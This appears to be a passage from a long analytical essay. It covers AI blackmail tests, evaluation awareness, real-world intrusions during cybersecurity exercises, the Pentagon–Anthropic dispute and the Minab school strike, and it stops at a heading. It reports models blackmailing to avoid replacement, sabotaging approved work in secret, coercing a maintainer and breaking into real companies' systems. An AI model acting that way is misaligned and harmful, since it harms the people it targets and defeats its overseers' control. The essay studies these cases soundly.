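Anthropic's best-known scenario, in which all the people are fictional, first appeared in the Claude 4 system card in May 2025. The full study, *Agentic Misalignment*, followed in June. In the main version, the model plays Alex, an agent that oversees email at a company called Summit Bridge and has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company now prefers a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace Alex that afternoon with a model that shares this outlook, and that Johnson is having an affair.

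Anthropic deliberately made this a dilemma. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. Like Thomson's failed brakes and steep valley sides, these details removed the alternatives, so the model seemed to have to choose between harming someone and failing at its goal. This left Anthropic with only one kind of misbehaviour to count, which made it easier to compare models.

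It ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers, then repeated it without the goal, so that the only motive left was the coming replacement. These are the blackmail rates for some of them:

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
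| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. Adding an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often. It also said that placing the important facts close together may have encouraged the models to use the affair, as a story would, and that it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail once a model is in this situation. To use invented figures, if a situation this extreme arose once in 10 million sessions and agents ran a billion sessions a year, there would be 100 such situations and about 96 attempts at blackmail each year. Anthropic's experiment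 could not provide real session figures.

### How the story spread

The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post that shares the study's title, that the blackmail attracted a lot of media attention as soon as the system card came out. When the full study appeared, VentureBeat wrote that the systems "didn't just malfunction" but "deliberately chose harmful actions". The study was similar in tone, with Anthropic attributing the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning". Fortune (2025) also reported the behaviour, adding that Anthropic had set up the tests to limit the models' choices.

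A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). This is one person's account of the motive, and it does not establish what any lawmaker did with the story. But it is unusually direct evidence that testers chose a scenario partly for its effect on an audience, as Stuart Russell had with *Slaughterbots*. The affair and the five o'clock deadline made the story easy to retell, but they made the rates it measured hard to apply to an ordinary office.

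### Chimpanzees, desserts and missing controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), published weeks after the study, twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared this kind of work to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They recall that a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers thought she had invented the phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and funding for the field then collapsed.

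Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people do not want, repeats several of these mistakes. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, such as the GPT-4 test. They object that a researcher did the browsing and suggested TaskRabbit, and ARC's transcript confirms this. They also say that studies often lack a proper control. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did, which could simply mean that models follow instructions.

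Their most useful suggestion is to keep the conflict in a scenario but change its subject. In many tests, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and researchers report the times it keeps working as resistance to shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert might also waver after learning that another is better, which would not be seen as dangerous. If models wavered about as often in both cases, the shutdown result would be alarming mostly because of its subject.

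The complaint about missing controls only partly applies to the blackmail study, which had one. The blackmail stopped when Anthropic removed the threat and the conflict, which is good evidence that they caused it. But this control changed the model's motive without giving it alternatives to blackmail. To find out how much the 96% blackmail rate depended on the lack of alternatives, Anthropic would need to compare it with the rate in a version where the chief executive answers his email. Anthropic did report that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them, which is what Summerfield and colleagues would expect.

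Summerfield and colleagues also dislike describing models as "willing" to do harm. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to commit violence offstage. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent with a working email account, because a message it sends in character still reaches a real recipient. The researchers want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

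### When a model suspects a test

A staged scenario is a poor guide to real behaviour if the model can detect the staging. Anthropic examined this by adding a notice asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model described the situation as an evaluation in 64.8% of 500 runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It described the situation as real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. Anthropic cautiously concluded that its tests might underestimate the problem.

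The notice raising the possibility of a test cut Opus 4's overall blackmail rate from at least 86% to at most about 30%. The upper figure assumes that the model blackmailed in every run where it gave no opinion (0.214 × 0.551 + 0.648 × 0.065 + 0.138). A model that thinks of this possibility unprompted could therefore pass while still being dangerous. Opus 4 may also have sometimes decided on blackmail first and then called the situation real, since its written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions.

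### The testers' reply

The testers can answer much of this criticism by making narrower claims. A single failure disproves the claim that safety training reliably prevents blackmail, but estimating how often the failure will happen takes much more evidence. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, say that scenarios give developers concrete failures to measure and guard against. One co-author works at the AI Security Institute, so opinion there is evidently divided.

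Lynch and colleagues gave models more choices than the blackmail study had. In one scenario, an agent working at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. It can go along with the experiment, refuse, block it openly or sabotage it in secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose secret sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The ten other models never acted covertly in a combined 200 runs, although many of them interfered openly without permission. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they had searched for failures in some models harder than in others. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never misbehaved could also still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

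Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It committed sabotage in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

Lynch and colleagues also point to a real case. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent had no secret affair to use as leverage, but it still tried to coerce someone who stood in the way of its task.

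### What caused the blackmail

By May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic had attributed the behaviour largely to a gap in safety training (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat conversations, so it taught Claude little about acting as an agent with tools. They think Claude fell back on patterns from its earlier training on text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In a public statement quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic blamed internet text "portraying AI as evil and self-preserving" and did not mention the training gap.

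This supports the comparison with an actor, but it also means that a contrived scenario led engineers to a real and fixable defect. Training on thousands of examples in which the model declined to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the bad action was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical problem worked just as well, with far less data.

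According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which makes the score weaker evidence of good behavior for the first of these models. After this training, Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

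### The flattering update

In late April 2025, a few weeks before the blackmail story broke, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model excessively flattering, so that it praised bad ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive users. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the influences that had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-launch measurements looked good and included no specific test for flattery.

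This was an ordinary engineering failure that reached a huge number of people. Testers had warned OpenAI, so it could have caught the problem. The blackmail scenario cannot have drawn attention away from the failure, because almost nobody had heard of the scenario yet. A staged test might even have helped, since a tester could have invented a user with a terrible business plan and checked whether the model praised it.

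### The tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

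All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises that an outside firm built. In each one, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when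 it realised the target was real.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that view in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and restarted Mythos 5 from various points. Stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour until the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless about the harm.

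A separate case supports that conclusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online during a test by the AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain those actions.

The incidents therefore combined an ordinary engineering failure with the kind of behaviour that staged scenarios are designed to find. Two safeguards might each have been enough: a properly sealed test would have kept the models away from real companies, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found them. Anthropic had weakened the second safeguard by leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training. The exercises teach a model to accept failure when something legitimately blocks its task, and Anthropic omitted them partly because employees found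 the version without them more usable. It now considers the omission a mistake.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict any of these incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the fourth incident, in January, although the released model was among those that scored zero for blackmail. Testers may have worried so much about an AI fighting for its survival that they overlooked one that would not give up on an impossible exercise. However, there is no sign that the blackmail work took time or money away from testing such an exercise, and the blackmail study had also examined harm done in pursuit of an assigned goal.

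Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, suspecting a test had made Opus 4 behave better. This may be because a model that suspects a test sees blackmail as a trap but sees attacking a simulated network as its assigned task. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model will behave better when it suspects a test.

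### The European Commission

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

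The Commission has reportedly asked about containment and testing, so the dramatic scenarios have not stopped it from pursuing the ordinary part of the failure. The law may be a bigger obstacle, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests on models before release, even when the models leave the test and break into somebody else's computers.

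## 2025 to 2026: A missile-attack hypothetical, a bombed school and military language models

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, put a hypothetical dilemma to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael wanted Anthropic to loosen its terms for military use of its Claude models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but it did not allow Claude to power fully autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. If missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them, Michael asked, would Anthropic refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons?

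Reports differ on when Michael asked this and what Amodei answered. Albergotti (2026), in Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, placed the exchange in early December and described hypersonic missiles. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei had said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. The Washington Post described a nuclear missile and a meeting in January 2026, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. A defense official told the Post that Amodei had replied, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. The Post treated this as the meeting Semafor had reported, so one of the dates is probably wrong, although Michael may have asked the question more than once.

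Anthropic told both outlets that this account of Amodei's answer was "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have let Claude support missile defence. The account of the phone call came from anonymous sources on the administration's side.

Michael's own account supports Anthropic on whether it agreed to missile defence. After the talks collapsed, he told the *All-In* podcast that he had spent three months giving the company scenarios, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Anthropic offered an exception for that, and then another when he described a drone swarm. Michael decided that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict everything the military might do with AI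 over the next 20 years. Amodei may still have given a clumsy first answer, but on this account Michael objected to negotiating exceptions at all.

The scenario was a valid counterexample to a flat ban on autonomous weapons, which would rule out some uses that few people oppose, and Anthropic conceded the point. But the need for some exceptions doesn't show that the military needs every lawful use. The contract could have exempted all systems that fire only at incoming missiles and drones, much as Stuart Russell leaves missile defence out of his proposed ban.

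Michael also picked an unusually easy case. He said an autonomous counterattack would be low risk "because it's in space", where there is little else to hit. The Patriot batteries that killed three British and American airmen in 2003 were also defending against missiles, but in airspace that friendly aircraft were using.

### Reliability and surveillance

In the missile hypothetical, Claude could stop the missiles, which set aside one of Anthropic's main objections, Amodei's worry that Claude would make mistakes. He wrote in a statement on 26 February that the best AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could not exercise the judgment of trained troops (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*). Engineers could test this claim by measuring error rates, such as how often a model mistakes a bus for a missile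 launcher.

The other half of the dispute concerned surveillance, on which the missile question had no bearing. Amodei argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless by itself, into a detailed profile of any citizen. He thought existing law did not account for this, so the Pentagon's demand for a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" might permit it. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Michael argued that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology.

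The Post wrote that the confrontation rested "in part on extreme hypotheticals and games of telephone". The missile question was probably one irritant among several. Officials believed that Anthropic had disapproved of Claude's use in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the company denied this. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over state AI laws and chip exports to China. There is little sign that the missile question drew attention away from the contract's real issues, since the articles that retold the story also explained reliability and surveillance.

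### The blacklisting and the courts

The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept its terms. Officials threatened that if the company refused, they would compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and label it a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

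Anthropic did not give in. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also applied the label. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic rejected.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see Claude's continued integration into its systems as a security risk (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply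 chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

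### The strike on Minab

The morning after Anthropic's deadline, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during classes.

The death toll is still uncertain. Iranian state media put it at 168, according to an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Other accounts from March gave 175 or more. Minab's prosecutor counted 156, and a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 in September, 123 of them children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The last two figures are probably the best available, because they are close together and came with breakdowns of the victims.

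Suspicion quickly fell on Claude. The Pentagon had just spent a week arguing in public about whether the model could be trusted with weapons, and Claude was already well known for blackmailing a fictional executive in a test. The military was also using it in Iran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and lets officers plan strikes. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Claude's role was to scan and summarise documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day.

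Neither account establishes that Claude was involved in the strike on the school. Maven could have recommended the site without Claude, because it draws on databases and image-recognition software that are not language models. In late March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed whether the military had used any kind of AI in the strike.

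### The note that never reached the database

The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Over the years, the Iranians walled the school off, gave it separate entrances and added a playground. Satellite images showed all of this. A Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school also had a website and a long public presence online.

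On 11 March, eleven days after the strike, the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a military inquiry (the text is in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026)). Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency record that still labelled the building a military target, and the missile hit the building they had aimed at.

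An intelligence analyst recorded the change in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never received the note. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies.

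A further, optional check called "target vetting" might have caught the error. Under American doctrine, commanders can ask intelligence staff to examine whether the information behind a target is accurate. It's unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

American forces had made a similar mistake without modern AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance was basic to intelligence work but had suffered because his staff were "spread thin", according to TRT World.

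### Baker's argument

Among those who chronicled this episode, the essayist Kevin Baker did the most to turn attention back to the database. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, published in the Guardian on 26 March, Baker (2026) complained that coverage had centred within days on whether Claude had selected the school. The essay's introduction says that rogue language models "had nothing to do with the targeting" and blames choices that people had made over many years.

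Baker thought the technology could do harm. He described the history of Maven, which Google began building before it withdrew and Palantir took over. According to Tom (2026), an admiring reader, Baker's central argument is that such systems put human decisions to kill beyond accountability, whether or not anyone intends it. If people ask why the chatbot chose a school, they may never ask who left a record uncorrected, who declined to pay for a new database or who approved the strike.

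Others had reached similar conclusions. The Philadelphia Inquirer column *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (8 March 2026) argued that the debate about AI obscured the responsibility of the Americans who ordered the attack. Ten days later, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school.

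The habit that Baker criticised continued. The AI Incident Database's entry on the strike, *Incident 1492*, lists Maven and Claude as allegedly implicated. An automated classifier labelled AI as the main cause, although one of the two news reports attached to the entry is Baker's own essay. In September the newsletter writer Erfan (2026) published *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although the article also blames old intelligence and cuts to the office responsible for protecting civilians.

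### Speed and scale

In July, the legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) agreed in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the question of whether an AI had mistaken the school for a military site was too narrow. But they drew a different lesson, arguing that AI probably did not create the bad record and that it turned the record into a strike faster than people could check it.

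Woodcock and Dorsey describe how targeting software affects its users. It shortens the time for each decision, multiplies the number of decisions, and presents its results so smoothly that people tend to accept them without asking how old the underlying data is. Like the air-defence operators whom Bode and Watts studied, an officer may approve every strike with little chance of catching a mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore value what they call friction, the slow steps in which somebody can have doubts. International law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and they worry that commanders will come to judge what is feasible by the pace of the software.

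They cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds, and that xAI's Grok generated some 2,000 of them. They also cite reports that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If one record in a thousand is as wrong as Minab's, a campaign against 5,000 targets will include about five such sites, however well the software works.

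A fast campaign could still include careful checks. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a site with recent images and search for it online, checking 5,000 targets would take 2,500 hours. About 52 people working twelve-hour shifts could do that in four days, and the American military could easily provide them. At 1,000 targets an hour, 500 people would have to be checking at any given moment. Analysts could also check fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, years before a war. The lack of checking at the reported pace of the first four days was therefore largely a choice about staff and priorities, but checking would be much harder at the pace the Pentagon wants.

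Woodcock and Dorsey quote a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, interviewed in a Sky documentary, whose account supports both explanations. He said that internal rules required analysts to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, that records had often gone much longer without review, and that senior staff knew this and accepted it. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that if commanders knew or should have known their data was out of date, relying on it may amount to recklessness. Adding faster software to such a database does not excuse the neglect, and it makes the neglect more dangerous.

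AI could also help correct the data. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the database with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. A program that did only this might well have found the school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Albergotti that the military needed the right balance between people and machines, and warned against "short-circuiting critical human review".

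Albergotti compared the outcry to the public reaction to driverless-car crashes, in which a single accident can outweigh a good average safety record. IIHS calculated a crash rate for Waymo, but nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for strikes planned with Maven, because that would require the number of strikes and a reliable count of the mistaken ones.

### What investigators have said

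The most detailed account of the Pentagon's inquiry comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they told Bloomberg that the military's records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare a target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts.

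If Bloomberg's account is right, each side was partly correct, because Baker and Albergotti identified the original error and Woodcock and Dorsey identified one reason nobody caught it. The account also contradicts the claim that AI had no part at all in the targeting. It implicates Maven's recommendations but does not show that Claude chose the school.

The evidence that the question about Claude drew attention away from the real cause is mixed. The question was prominent, and the database's faults had been on record since at least 2020. But officials had neglected the database long before anyone suspected Claude, so the suspicion cannot explain their neglect. At most, it briefly delayed public attention to the real cause, since the New York Times reported the outdated data within two weeks. The interest in AI may even have increased scrutiny. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress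 wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that month to ask how far the military had used AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a war crime.

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the compound next door. This is consistent with the account that an outdated record led to the strike, because a missile aimed at a building by mistake would still hit that building. The mission's findings are not binding, and the US government did not answer its requests for information.

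The Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the strike. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, but the Pentagon did not publish the findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July, and in October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. Bloomberg then reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date.

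## What media counts, experiments and funding records show about displacement

Nobody seems to have counted how much of the Minab coverage went to Claude and how much to the outdated target record, so the case for displacement there rests on impressions. Researchers have made such counts for driverless cars and for AI policy in general. Two political scientists have also tested experimentally whether frightening headlines make people care less about other harms.

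### Academic papers and company reports

Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, compared what academics and companies wrote about the ethics of driverless cars. They searched two databases for work that combined a term such as "driverless" with "ethics" or "moral". After they removed duplicates and irrelevant results, 238 papers remained, and more than half mentioned the trolley problem. They also collected 86 business and technical documents from 29 of the 66 companies that had permission to test driverless cars in California. None of these documents described a trolley case, and the closest was Nuro's remark about putting people ahead of cargo.

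The first result is a share of ethics papers, because the search was designed to find those. An engineering paper on detecting pedestrians at night would have counted only if it also discussed ethics. The result therefore shows that one puzzle dominated a small field, but not that researchers as a whole neglected pedestrian detection. This field is one of the likelier places to find displacement, because a philosopher who spends a year on runaway cars has a year less for accountability or privacy.

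Even there, the trolley problem may have prompted more research than it displaced. Ethical debates about transport used to concern topics like cost-benefit analysis and fair pricing, and Martinho and colleagues describe the amount of attention to driverless cars as new to the field. Some of those 238 papers probably exist only because the trolley problem drew researchers to the subject.

The second result is weaker than it looks. The companies were writing for investors, customers and regulators, and they had reason to avoid the question after Mercedes was criticized for answering it publicly in 2016. More than half of the companies with permits contributed no documents. Engineers may have discussed dilemmas privately, though von Hugo's remark that 99% of the work went into preventing them suggests they didn't do so often.

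The companies' choice of topics is more informative. More of them addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other ethical issue, and some described slowing down where a parked car or truck might hide a pedestrian. None addressed fairness or discrimination. They left out both the trolley problem and the question many of its critics wanted to ask instead, which is how a fleet of cars distributes risk among different people.

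### Two years of European news

By the middle of the 2020s the dilemma had almost vanished from European news about driverless cars. Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*, a joint publication of the European Commission and the European Parliament's research service, examined 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025. The articles came from a list of 581 popular news sites across the EU. A machine-learning program labelled them by frame, meaning the perspective from which an article presents its subject:

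| Frame | Share |
|---|---|
| Capacity and resources | 20.0% |
| Security and defence | 13.2% |
| Health and safety | 6.1% |
| Economic | 5.3% |
| Fairness and equality | 0.3% |
| Morality | 0.2% |

If the last figure is a share of all the articles, it amounts to about six in two years.

The program could have missed some trolley stories, because an article about whom a car should hit might reasonably count as health and safety. The security figure may also be too high, because the search terms included "unmanned vehicles", which would pick up some articles about military drones. Neither problem is likely to hide many trolley stories, since none of the ten biggest clusters of similar articles was about dilemmas.

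The biggest cluster, with 162 articles, was about the launch of Tesla's robotaxi. An investigation into Tesla's Autopilot accounted for 1.5% of the coverage, or about 44 articles. The busiest day was 11 October 2024, when Elon Musk unveiled the Cybercab and the sites published 53 articles. If anything crowded out reports of engineering failures in these years, it was much more likely to be product launches than philosophy.

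These figures begin more than five years after the Moral Machine's results came out, so they can't show what effect the dilemma had when it was most popular. Some evidence from that time comes from 359 articles on autonomous driving that five leading German newspapers and news sites published between May 2017 and October 2018, a period that includes the publication of the German ethics code and the death of Elaine Herzberg. Safety was the risk they mentioned most, although 71% of the articles did not explain how the vehicles work. Articles published within two weeks of an accident contained slightly more technical detail than the rest, so crashes could still prompt coverage of the engineering while the dilemma was famous.

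### The distraction argument of 2023

In 2023 critics extended the complaint about displacement from cars to AI as a whole. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, and leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government began preparing a summit on AI safety for November.

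AI ethics researchers objected that this talk drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". In August, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not AI's imagined power to wipe out humanity.

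The journal *Nature* took their side in a June editorial. It argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It said such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, and called it a magician's sleight of hand. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quoted that phrase and replied that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) had made a similar reply in *Time*.

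Most versions of the argument asserted that attention had moved but didn't explain how. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* explained the shift by arguing that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other on where to direct it. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested why those cues might mislead. Vivid thought experiments make future AI very easy to talk about, even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

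*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

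The paper found little support for either premise. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the question, but readers can check these examples.

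The Californian example is weaker evidence than it seems. Legislators spent time on the bill before they passed it and Newsom vetoed it, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some distraction. They argue that critics haven't demonstrated it, which doesn't show that it didn't happen.

The argument has continued since the events that prompted it. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

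### Testing the argument on readers

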